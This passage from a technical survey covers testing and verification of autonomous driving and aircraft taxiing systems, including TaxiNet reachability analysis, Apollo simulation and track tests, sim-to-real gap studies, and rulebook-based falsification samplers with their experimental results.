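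The calculation took about 6.5 hours. The researchers estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days, but a falsifier would not simulate them all. Random simulation took 145 runs on average to find the failure involving the marking, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run. The main benefit of the researchers' method is that it maps all the unsafe states, which makes different kinds of failure easier to recognise. The method becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Adding cloud type and rain to the grid, for example, would multiply the number of images.

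A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), found that the size of the network's error poorly predicts whether the plane will leave the runway.

### Bright and dark conditions

Another approach replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each error. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) did this for TaxiNet by dividing positions and headings into a few classes and modelling the system as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Watson, Alur and colleagues built separate tables for bright and dark images in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones.

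They then calculated the probability of straying too far from the centreline within 40 time steps, for a plane that starts centred and straight with at least 90% probability. The worst-case probability was 3% in bright conditions and 55% in dark ones. Pooling all the images in one table gave 31%, about ten times too high for bright conditions and much too low for dark ones.

These probabilities are calculated on the assumption that errors at successive steps are independent once the plane's state is known. Errors caused by the shadow and the crossing are probably not independent, because each stays in view for several seconds and can keep misleading the network. Repeated errors in the same direction carry the plane further off course than errors that partly cancel out, so the true risk could be higher.

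Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, used data on TaxiNet's errors to build a shield, a program that blocks steering commands if they might be unsafe given uncertainty about the plane's position. At the setting with the fewest failures, the shield they consider the strongest option still let the plane fail in 25.5% of simulated runs and left it stuck in another 21.5% by blocking every command. The mathematical guarantee is also weak. Even if every permitted command is safe with 95% probability, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.95^20, or about 36%.

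### Guarantees for generated images

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues proved that a small taxiing network keeps the plane on the runway if its images come from a particular generator. The generator is a second neural network, which they trained to produce a runway image from the plane's offset, its heading and two numbers that stand for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They joined the two networks into one that takes four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which makes it small enough for verification tools.

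They divided the possible offsets and headings into cells. For each cell c, the tools computed the range of steering commands that any generated image could cause, and from that the set of cells the plane could reach next. F(c) is 1 for cells off the runway, and for all others it is

F(c) = the maximum of F(c′) over the cells c′ reachable from c.

If F(c) = 0, no sequence of generated images can take the plane off the runway from that cell. If F(c) = 1, the result is inconclusive, because the computed ranges may include commands that never occur.

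The proof rules out failures, which no number of successful simulations can do, but only for images the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 X-Plane images of a single 200 m stretch, so the proof does not cover a crossing runway or an afternoon shadow missing from those images. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a smaller generator that reproduces the runway more faithfully. It scored 0.904 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, compared with 0.855 for the larger of the two earlier generators. But they also trained it on simulated images, and they note that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark based on Katz and colleagues' combined network.

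Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on a real aircraft, though not necessarily with TaxiNet. According to Warwick (*Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*), the company demonstrated a machine-learning system with a Cessna Caravan at a NASA research centre. The tests were part of a project with the European Union's aviation regulator to work out what requirements safety-related AI would have to meet. Boeing (2025) describes its automated taxiing as steering the plane from the gate to the runway while pilots constantly monitor it.

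## Apollo in simulation and on a test track

The TaxiNet team tested its aircraft only in a flight simulator. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues searched for failures in a digital copy of GoMentum Station, a test facility in California, and then repeated selected cases at the real facility with a real car. The car ran Apollo, open-source self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detects other road users, predicts where they will go, and plans a path around them. The same software drove a virtual car in LGSVL, a simulator made by the electronics company LG. Three of the paper's authors had helped develop the simulator.

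### A right turn and a hesitating pedestrian

In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses its path. Partway across, the pedestrian stops for a moment and then walks on. The Scenic program leaves three parameters open: when the pedestrian starts to walk, how far they get before stopping, and how long they hesitate.

The specification requires the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian at all times, so the robustness of a run is the smallest distance minus 2.5 m. VerifAI chose the parameter values for 1,294 simulations, and about 2% of these violated the specification.

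A track test needs a closed site, a crew and a real car, so the researchers could repeat only a few of the simulated cases. They used the simulation results to choose seven cases that were unsafe, clearly safe, or marginal, meaning the car only just kept its distance. They did 23 runs, about three per case, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. If they had instead picked 23 simulated cases at random, there would have been a 63% chance (0.98^23) that none of them was unsafe.

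### Eight unsafe and fifteen safe runs

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe or marginal | 15 | 1 | 14 |

The paper's two main figures come from these counts. On the track, 62.5% of the runs based on unsafe cases were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of the runs based on safe cases were safe.

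With so few runs, both figures are very imprecise. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 24% to 91% for the first figure and 68% to 99.8% for the second. The true uncertainty is larger because there were only seven cases, and repeated runs of the same case tend to end similarly.

The results suggest that simulation is useful for choosing track tests. Simulation had marked eight of the 23 runs as unsafe, and those eight included five of the six runs that were actually unsafe. If simulation had no predictive value and the runs were independent, an overlap at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

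The track results give much less support for trusting a case because it was safe in simulation. Suppose the two rates applied to the whole scenario. Out of 1,000 cases, 20 would be unsafe in simulation, and 12 or 13 of those would be unsafe on the track. Of the other 980, one in 15, or about 65, would be unsafe on the track. Five out of six cases that were unsafe on the track would then have been safe in simulation. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the researchers deliberately included marginal cases among the 15 runs, but ruling it out would take many more track runs of ordinary safe cases.

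### Comparing the trajectories

Two runs can both be safe and still look quite different, so Fremont and colleagues also compared the car's trajectories in simulation and on the track. They used two measures that allow for differences in timing. Dynamic time warping pairs the points of one trajectory with points of the other, in order, so that the total distance between the pairs is as small as possible. The Skorokhod metric also lets one trajectory speed up or slow down to match the other, but it counts the change in timing as part of the difference. For trajectories x and y and a retiming r, it is

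the minimum over r of max( max |r(t) − t|, max ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ ).

Suppose the real car follows exactly the simulated path at 5 m/s, but one second late. At any moment, the two cars are 5 m apart. Dynamic time warping gives a distance close to zero, because nearly every point has an exact match. The Skorokhod distance is at most 1 if one second counts as much as one metre. Timing matters in this scenario because a car at that speed covers the 2.5 m safety margin in half a second.

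Repeated simulations of the same case did not produce identical trajectories either, and the researchers measured the distances between them. If a track run differs from a simulation by no more than simulations differ from each other, the difference is not evidence of a gap between simulation and reality. The variation also makes the labels less certain, since a marginal case could be safe in one simulation and unsafe in another.

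### Perception, prediction and planning

Apollo's logs from the track contained signs of faults in perception, prediction and planning. In this scenario, a perception fault would mean that Apollo lost track of the dummy or put it in the wrong place. A prediction fault would mean that Apollo detected the dummy but wrongly predicted its movement, for example that it would stay where it had paused. A planning fault would mean that Apollo made a reasonable prediction but still chose a path too close to the dummy.

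These are only suspected causes. A test like the one in the aircraft study would give Apollo the dummy's true position and repeat the turn. Logs can show that a prediction was wrong, but not whether the car would have stopped in time with a correct one.

### Ten scenarios for the AV Test Challenge

In 2021, the engineering association IEEE held a competition in which teams tested self-driving software in simulation. Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, tested Apollo 6.0 in LG's simulator. They wrote Scenic programs for ten situations from an NHTSA report and checked four rules:

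- Distance: the centre of Apollo's car stays at least 5 m from the centre of any other vehicle.
- Time to collision: at their current velocities, the two vehicles are always at least 2 seconds from coming within 5 m of each other.
- Progress: the car ends up at least 11 m from where it started.
- Lane: the car's average distance from the centre of its lane is less than 0.5 m.

They ran each scenario for 30 minutes with each of two VerifAI samplers, Halton and the multi-armed bandit. The bandit did not find significantly more violations. These are the combined numbers of runs that broke each rule:

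| Apollo's task | Runs | Distance | Time to collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes or merge at low speed | 108 | 108 | 108 | 2 | 68 |
| Follow a car | 109 | 20 | 22 | 9 | 0 |
| Park between cars | 103 | 103 | 99 | 19 | 78 |
| Respond to a school bus | 120 | 111 | 116 | 0 | 0 |
| Respond to an oncoming car that encroaches on its lane | 129 | 77 | 77 | 16 | 14 |
| Respond to a crossing pedestrian | 121 | 104 | 104 | 13 | 5 |
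| Cross an intersection as an oncoming car turns left | 119 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn left as a car crosses from the side | 113 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Turn right as a car passes from the side | 108 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn left as a pedestrian crosses | 118 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

As in the overtaking tests in CARLA, many of these violations are not dangerous. For example, a car that parks between two others normally breaks the distance rule when it pulls up beside one of them, and a car that changes lanes has to leave the centre of its lane. Violations of the first two rules are also largely the same events, because a moving car that is already within 5 m of another generally breaks both.

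The counts of zero violations are doubtful too. Viswanadha and colleagues noticed that in several runs at intersections, Apollo got stuck at a stop sign and never completed its turn. A car that drives 11 m to a stop sign and stays there can satisfy all four rules, so some of the runs without violations may have ended before Apollo faced the traffic the scenario was about. A rule requiring Apollo to leave the intersection on the correct road would have flagged these runs.

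Watching the simulations was more informative than the counts. Apollo sometimes ignored pedestrians even though its display showed that it had detected them, which points to a fault after perception. It also sometimes stopped far beyond the white line at an intersection. In the car-following scenario, it reportedly hit the car ahead in a few dozen runs. The table lists only 20 distance violations for that scenario, so some of the collisions probably happened in other runs.

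Some progress violations came from the test setup. The program that connected the tools sometimes failed to send Apollo its destination, so the car barely moved. Viswanadha and colleagues had included the progress rule partly to detect this.

Another entry, *ViSTA* (2021), combined handwritten and automatically generated tests, and evaluated Apollo using measurements and human judgement. It found several problems with the software.

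### LG stops work on the simulator

Both Apollo studies are now difficult to repeat exactly because LG suspended active development of the simulator on 1 January 2022. According to minutes of the Autoware Foundation (2022), which oversees the self-driving software Autoware, LG had told the team to work on areas more strategically important to its business.

LG left the simulator's source code on GitHub, but the last release, 2021.3, also needs an online service to download maps and vehicles and to start simulations. LG promised a reasonable effort to keep that service running until at least 30 June 2022 and had no plans to publish the service's code. Volunteers began building a local replacement called *SORA SVL*. A Scenic program that uses only the general driving library can run in CARLA instead, but the same failures may not appear there.

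### Finding the scene in recorded data

Checking hundreds of simulated failures on a track would take too much work, so Kim and colleagues search labelled recordings for matching scenes instead.

A recorded scene matches a Scenic program if each object in the program can be paired with a different object in the recording so that the recorded values have nonzero probability (or probability density) under the program. The recording may contain additional objects, so a program for two cars at right angles also matches a scene with a third car nearby.

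The algorithm translates the program into equations and inequalities and uses a solver to check whether any values satisfy them all. A single formula for the whole program soon becomes too large, so the algorithm uses Scenic's expression forest to check one property at a time. After checking a property, such as the ego's position, it replaces that part of the program with the recorded value and moves on to the next.

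The solver sometimes has to check several properties together. For example, a program may place two cars relative to a random `spot` on the curb. The labels include the cars but not the spot, so the solver must check whether any single spot is consistent with both cars' positions.

A program written to generate scenes may be too strict for this search. Scenic's default car faces exactly along the road, which a real car almost never does. Several programs in the experiment therefore let cars deviate by up to 15 degrees.

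The 700 photographs in the test described earlier came from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and each had at most four labelled objects. The algorithm's results compare with those of the three human searchers as follows:

| Scenario | Matches all three people chose | Matches the algorithm returned |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing the ego's path | 5 | 7 |
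| Ego driving against traffic, with another vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

Twelve of the algorithm's 20 additional matches were correct, and the other eight came from the labelling errors already mentioned. Requiring all three people to agree makes them look worse than they were, since one or two of them may have spotted some of the "missed" images.

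The algorithm took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario to search all the images, so at least 68 minutes for all five. A person took about an hour. The algorithm's advantage is that it removes the manual work.

The labels also limit which failures the method can check. The nuScenes labels in this experiment gave only an object's position, heading and type. A search for the failure with traffic cones in front of an orange vehicle would return vehicles of every colour, and someone would have to pick out the orange ones. Recordings can show whether a network misses a pedestrian in a real image, but they can't react to the software, so they can't show whether Apollo would then have braked in time. For this reason they cannot replace the track runs at GoMentum.

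For video, Kim and colleagues turn each object's behaviour into a state machine, with states such as "follow lane" and "change lanes". An algorithm then checks whether the recorded manoeuvres are a possible path through it. GPT-4o was right about 12 of the 20 test clips and Claude 3.5 about 9, compared with 16 for the algorithm. The comparison favoured the algorithm, which received labels for every object's position and manoeuvres, while the language models saw only the video and had to identify the objects correctly for an answer to count. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

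The number of objects is a more lasting problem. When the program and the recording each had eight objects, there were up to 8! = 40,320 ways to pair them, and the search reached its 10-second limit.

### Failures on a model car

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured the gap with more repetitions and looked for its causes. They used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor on indoor tracks, and a digital copy of the car and tracks. They tested a single neural network that turned camera images into steering commands, and a modular system with separate software for planning, control, and detecting obstacles from depth data.

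They ran each system in up to four ways: entirely in simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, in mixed reality (the real car receiving real sensor data with virtual objects added), and entirely in the real world. Both systems completed an easy course without failures in all four. These are the combinations in which a system crashed or left the track in at least some runs:

| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real world |
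|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, same course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the first row, simulation produced failures that did not happen in reality, and in the other two rows it missed failures that did. The network had been trained only on real camera images, so the rendered ones may have caused the simulated failures in the first row.

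To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so perception had caused the failures. The average distance between the simulated and real trajectories also fell, from 1.37 to 0.25 m. This is stronger evidence than the GoMentum logs because the researchers changed one part of the system and repeated the test.

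Perception mattered more here than the simulated car's inaccurate motion. The simulated car made left turns with a radius 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. An error of that proportion could matter more on a full-size car at higher speeds.

Mixed reality matched the real world best, partly because most of the sensor data was real. It needs a real car and a suitable site, so it can't replace thousands of simulations. But it would work as an intermediate step in a study like the one at GoMentum, where researchers could use a virtual pedestrian instead of the dummy until they had narrowed down the cases.

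Computing delays can also make simulated and real tests differ. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats them as a separate cause, alongside vehicle physics and sensing. At 50 m/s, a car travels 5 m during a 0.1-second delay. The paper also recommends checking for "performance flips", in which one system outperforms another in simulation but does worse in reality. This check matters to developers who use simulation to choose between versions of their software.

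Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the gap, including the one at GoMentum. Of these, 132 measured the gap, 179 tried to reduce it, and 76 did both. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as how closely the images matched and whether the car drove safely. Without both, it is hard to know whether more realistic images make safety test results more reliable. Even studies that report both don't necessarily show that differences in the images caused differences in the driving.

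## Searching for violations of ranked driving rules

A driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, swerved and missed a person who had fallen off a scooter in front of it, Fox 7 Austin's *Caught on video* reports. *ScenicRules*, which uses the case as an example, adds that the car moved into the lane on its left and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. The car could not both avoid the rider and stay in its lane.

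If a specification requires a car to stay in its lane and avoid hitting a rider, either swerving out of the lane or hitting the rider violates it. A falsifier would record either run as a failure, although hitting the rider is far worse. To distinguish them, the tester has to state which rule matters more.

### Rules with priorities

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to specify driving behavior with rules, developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. A rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a number r(x). Zero means the outcome complies fully, and larger numbers mean worse violations. A speed-limit rule could multiply the time the car spent speeding by how far its top speed exceeded the limit. A rule against hitting people could measure the kinetic energy transferred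 to human bodies, so that a slower impact counts as a smaller violation when the car cannot avoid one.

A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority relation between them. For any two rules, one may rank above the other, they may have equal rank, or the rulebook may leave them unranked (the papers say "incomparable"). *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly. Staying on the drivable area has the same rank as respecting the lane direction, and the safety of property and the safety of animals are unranked relative to each other.

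Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if a higher-ranked rule compensates for everything that x does worse:

whenever r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ ranked above r has r′(x) < r′(y).

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has an obstacle in its lane and four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
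| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Censi and colleagues' rulebook ranks "don't get blocked" highest and "keep the path short" lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between, unranked against each other. Under this ranking, path a is the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But the ranking doesn't determine whether b or c is better. Path b is best if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and c is best if clearance ranks higher. Censi and colleagues consider the missing ranking useful because a regulator can fix the most important priorities and leave the others to manufacturers.

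The ranking of rules can change what a car does in an emergency. In one planning experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 m away, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. It could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 13 m to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. The researchers then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding those that others cause. With this ranking, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed, but was not at fault. Censi and colleagues argue that such priorities should be set by regulation after a public debate, not by engineers.

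At the time, nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that fully covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

### The trouble with weights

A more common method is to multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. *ScenicRules* lists several driving benchmarks that do this, including nuPlan and CommonRoad. Suppose the penalty for a run is 1,000 times the severity of any collision plus the number of seconds spent outside the lane. A light touch with a severity of 0.01 then adds 10 to the penalty, so a car that avoids it by spending 11 seconds outside the lane gets a higher penalty than a car that stays in its lane and makes contact. With a weight of a million, the same problem occurs for touches with a severity below about 0.00001. As long as severity can be arbitrarily small, no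 finite weight gives collisions strict priority.

A weighted sum also orders any two outcomes or makes them tie, so it cannot leave a pair unranked. It does suit rules of equal rank, and Censi and colleagues allow merging such rules by adding them with positive weights.

Engineers still use weights to express priorities because they are fast to compute with. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe a controller that sorts driving rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Its penalty weights differ by orders of magnitude from tier to tier. The researchers state that this only biases the car towards the higher tiers, since a large enough gain in a lower one can still outweigh a safety violation. The controller also squares the violations, so a violation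 of 0.1 is penalised only a hundredth as much as a violation of 1. Using weights lets it find a new plan in a median of 28 milliseconds, fast enough to replan ten times a second, whereas enforcing strict priorities would mean solving several optimisation problems in sequence each time.

Strict priority can also be too strict. If avoiding collisions ranks first, the slightest reduction in collision risk outweighs any delay, and a car might hardly ever enter a busy road. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a tolerance γ and replaces its violation with

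max(risk − γ, 0).

All plans with a risk below γ count as equally good under that rule, so they are compared on the lower-ranked rules. The designer chooses how to measure risk, for example as the expected violation or the average violation over the worst 10% of cases.

### Comparing two counterexamples

A falsifier prefers worse outcomes, so Viswanadha and colleagues reversed the comparison when they added rulebooks to VerifAI in 2021. They describe a run x by a list of robustness values ρ₁(x), ρ₂(x), …, one for each objective, where a lower value is worse for the vehicle. They write ρ(x₁) ≻ ρ(x₂) if, for every objective i on which x₂ has the lower value, x₁ has a lower value than x₂ on some objective j ranked above i.

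In their example with six objectives, ρ₁ and ρ₅ both rank above ρ₃, which ranks above ρ₄. The rulebook leaves ρ₁ and ρ₅ unranked against each other. The first two runs below are theirs, and run C is an addition:

| Run | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | ρ₃ | ρ₄ | ρ₅ | ρ₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Run B is worse than A on ρ₅ and better on ρ₃. Because ρ₅ ranks above ρ₃, B is the more serious run. An equally weighted sum would rate A and B as equal, since the values for each add up to 6. Similarly, run C is more serious than A because ρ₁ ranks above ρ₃. But B and C cannot be compared, since B is worse on ρ₅, C is worse on ρ₁, and neither objective ranks above the other.

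### The multi-objective bandit

The sampler that Viswanadha and colleagues built on this ordering divides each feature's range into buckets, like the single-objective bandit described earlier. It reduces each run to a pattern of broken and unbroken objectives and keeps a list of the worst patterns so far. For each pattern on the list, it counts how often each bucket produced it. The search then goes as follows:

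1. The sampler tries every bucket once.
2. For each bucket, it adds up the counts for all the patterns on the list. This total, as a share of the bucket's runs, is the bucket's reward.
3. It adds a bonus for buckets with few tries, picks the bucket with the highest score for each feature, and draws a random value inside it.
4. After the simulation, it compares the new pattern with the list, and adds it if no pattern there outranks it.
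5. It deletes every pattern that the new one outranks, along with that pattern's counts.
6. If the run's pattern is on the list, it adds one to the count of each bucket that the run used.

Suppose objectives 1 and 2 are unranked against each other and both rank above objective 3. The first failing run breaks only objective 3, and that pattern goes on the list. A later run that breaks objective 1 replaces it. If the next run breaks only objective 2, the list keeps both patterns, and buckets that lead to either one receive rewards. A run that breaks objectives 1 and 2 together would replace them both.

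Step 5 should delete only patterns that are strictly less serious than the one step 4 has just added. Every pattern outranks itself under the definition of ≻, so step 5, taken literally, would delete the new pattern too.

### Five cars at an intersection

To test the sampler, Viswanadha and colleagues had the ego and five other vehicles drive towards a four-way intersection from random positions and either turn or go straight. Each of the five objectives required the ego to stay at least 5 m from a different vehicle. The researchers tried a complete ranking of the objectives, a partial ranking and no ranking.

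With either ranking, the search found violations of four of the five objectives using one simulator and all five using parallel simulators. Without a ranking, it found violations of three using one simulator and four using parallel simulators. When the researchers merged the objectives into one that counted as violated only if the ego vehicle came too close to all five vehicles, the cross-entropy sampler found no counterexamples.

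The merged version probably failed because it counts a run that breaks four objectives as a success, just like a run that breaks none. Its sampler therefore has nothing to learn from until it happens to find a run that breaks every objective. But the merged version also used a different sampler, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

The benefit of ranking is less certain, because it is one extra broken objective in each setting and the paper gives no results from repeated searches. The number of broken objectives is also an odd measure for a ranked search, because under the complete ranking, a run that breaks only the first objective is more serious than one that breaks the other four.

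### The error value

In 2024, Chang, Xu and colleagues criticised the bandit sampler for discarding too much information, in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*. In their example with five strictly ranked rules, the search first finds a run that breaks the four lower rules and then one that breaks only the top rule. Because the new pattern outranks the old one, the sampler deletes everything it had learned about breaking the four lower rules, which could have helped it find a run that breaks all five.

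Their alternative gives every run a single error value, which is the sum of the error weights of the rules it breaks. A rule with m rules ranked below it has an error weight of 2^m, so the weights in the example are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking all four lower rules gives 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15, which is less than the 16 for breaking only the top rule.

A rule always outweighs all the rules ranked below it put together. To see why, list the m rules below it so that each comes after any rules that rank below it. The first has a weight of 1, the second at most 2, the third at most 4, and so on, so together they weigh at most

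1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1.

This is a weighted sum, but it preserves strict priority because each rule counts only as broken or unbroken, so the earlier problem with arbitrarily small collisions cannot arise.

The guarantee does not extend to unranked rules. Suppose rules A and B are unranked against each other, and A has one rule below it while B has three. Breaking A gives an error value of 2 and breaking B gives 8, so B is treated as four times as serious even though the rulebook does not rank it above A. Minor violations can also add up to more than a violation of A, since breaking three unranked rules with nothing below them gives a combined error value of 3.

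The error value also ignores how badly a run breaks a rule, whereas Chang and colleagues' ordering compares degrees of violation. They state that a run has a higher error value whenever it is worse under the ordering. Suppose run 1 breaks the top rule by 2 m, and run 2 breaks it by 1 m and also breaks a lower rule. Run 1 is worse under the ordering, but run 2 has the higher error value. The statement is true only if the ordering also counts each rule as either broken or unbroken.

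### Learning from every failure

The new sampler keeps two totals for each bucket. After each run, it adds the run's error value to E and the largest possible error value to C, for every bucket that the run used. It then picks the bucket with the highest

E/C + √δ · √(ln t / C),

where t counts the iterations and δ controls how much the sampler explores. The first term is roughly the bucket's average error value on a scale from 0 to 1. Since E never shrinks, a new worst case doesn't erase what the sampler learned from earlier ones.

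However, averaging weakens the priorities. In the example with five rules, a bucket where every run breaks the four lower rules averages 15, while one where half the runs break only the top rule averages 8, so the sampler favours the first bucket.

Chang and colleagues also let priorities change during a run. When a stalled car blocks the lane far ahead, staying on the correct side of the centreline ranks above avoiding the obstruction, so that the ego doesn't cross the line too early. Close to the stalled car, the order reverses, and once the ego has passed, the obstruction rule no longer applies. The researchers split each run into segments with a fixed rulebook and use a separate sampler for each segment. In another scenario, a robot must first keep away from a person and later bring that person a box, two requirements that no single fixed rulebook could contain without contradiction.

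They compared their sampler with the bandit and with Halton sampling on ten segments, using 900 runs per segment for driving and 600 for the robot. These are the average error values, as a share of the maximum:

| Segment | New sampler | Bandit | Halton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled car, far away | 0.313 | 0.169 | 0.100 |
| Stalled car, close | 0.725 | 0.668 | 0.516 |
| Stalled car, after passing | 0.571 | 0.753 | 0.299 |
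| Lane change, before | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.289 |
| Lane change, after | 0.471 | 0.437 | 0.297 |
| Approaching an intersection | 0.547 | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Turning right there | 0.819 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| Driving away from it | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.251 |
| Robot fetches the box | 0.743 | 0.776 | 0.748 |
| Robot delivers the box | 0.836 | 0.824 | 0.822 |

The new sampler beat the bandit in eight of the ten segments. Some of the differences are small, and the paper doesn't report the spread across the three random seeds. The highest error value in each segment was the same for all three samplers. The new sampler therefore found serious failures more often, but by this measure it found none that Halton sampling missed.

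Part of the gain may come from exploring less. The driving experiments used δ = 2. With that setting, the exploration bonus is the same as the bandit's, except that C grows with each run by the largest possible error value instead of by 1. With five strictly ranked rules, that value is 31, so the bonus is smaller by a factor of about 5.6 (√31). Chang and colleagues say their samples were more diverse than the bandit's, but the plot they cite for this used δ = 8.

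### Nineteen rules in seven groups

The rulebooks in these experiments were small. *ScenicRules*, released in February 2026 by Chang, Seshia, Wongpiromsarn and others, collects 19 rules from earlier work and combines them with Scenic programs. The rules cover collisions, time to collision, clearance on each side, the drivable area, the correct side of the road, speed, lane keeping, progress and comfort, among other things.

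Each rule has a violation score. For collisions, the score is based on changes in kinetic energy. For leaving the drivable area, the score includes the area of the car that is outside. That area stops growing once the whole car is outside, so the score also includes the square of the car's distance from the drivable area.

Nineteen rules allow more than 10³⁵ different rankings, far too many to consider one by one. The researchers therefore sort the rules into groups and rank the groups:

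| Group, from highest to lowest in the baseline | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical | direct safety of road users |
| Road compliance | keeping to the structure of the road |
| Safety-enhancing | safer and smoother traffic |
| Social interpretability | behaviour that others can predict |
| Precautionary | reducing possible later risks |
| Progress and passenger comfort (two groups) | reaching the destination smoothly |

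Seven groups have only 7! = 5,040 strict orders, and a user can adapt the baseline by moving a whole group. Progress might rank above road compliance for an ambulance on duty, and the precautionary and safety-enhancing groups might move up for a car with weak brakes.

The baseline ranking also leads to clear answers that some drivers would dispute. The paper describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. This was the wrong choice under the baseline, which ranks staying on the correct side above comfort.

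### Agreement with human judgements

To check the ranking, the researchers used data from Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*. Sixty-five people watched pairs of simulated drives through the same traffic situation and chose the more reasonable one. They compared 1,682 pairs from 92 scenarios, with about 24 votes per pair. A statistical model turned the votes into a score for each drive, and the higher score in a pair determines the human preference. These are the shares of pairs on which each method agreed with that preference:

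| Method | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| *ScenicRules* baseline | 80.9 ± 1.8 |
| *ScenicRules* with tuned thresholds | 81.8 ± 2.0 |
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook, with a decision tree for unranked pairs | 78.4 ± 2.8 |
| Logistic regression | 79.1 ± 2.5 |
| Random forest | 82.3 ± 2.4 |

The median annotator agreed with the overall preference on 84.1% of pairs. The baseline comes close to that, which is a good result for a ranking that the researchers did not fit to the data. A method could still score higher than the median annotator by matching the majority on pairs where many individuals don't. On 180 pairs, the vote was no more lopsided than 60 to 40.

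The data mostly test the middle of the ranking. Helou and colleagues report that collisions were much rarer in their drives than lane and vehicle-clearance violations. *ScenicRules* left out progress and comfort because of data limitations. The drives also took place in sunny weather without traffic lights, and other road users did not react to the ego vehicle.

Choosing a separate order of the groups for each scenario raised agreement to 86%. But with the safety-critical group fixed at the top, the other four groups in the test can be ordered in 24 ways, and each scenario has only about 18 pairs. If the researchers chose and scored the orders on the same pairs, as their description suggests, some of the gain comes from overfitting.

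One of these scenarios does reveal a gap in the rules. Several pedestrians walk close to the ego, and the baseline favours swerving to give them more room. Most annotators preferred the ego to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. The rules don't account for who is responsible, although Censi and colleagues had drawn that distinction for collisions.

The exact wording of a rule also matters. When the researchers required only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the preferred drive changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by 2 points.

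### Choosing 227 scenarios

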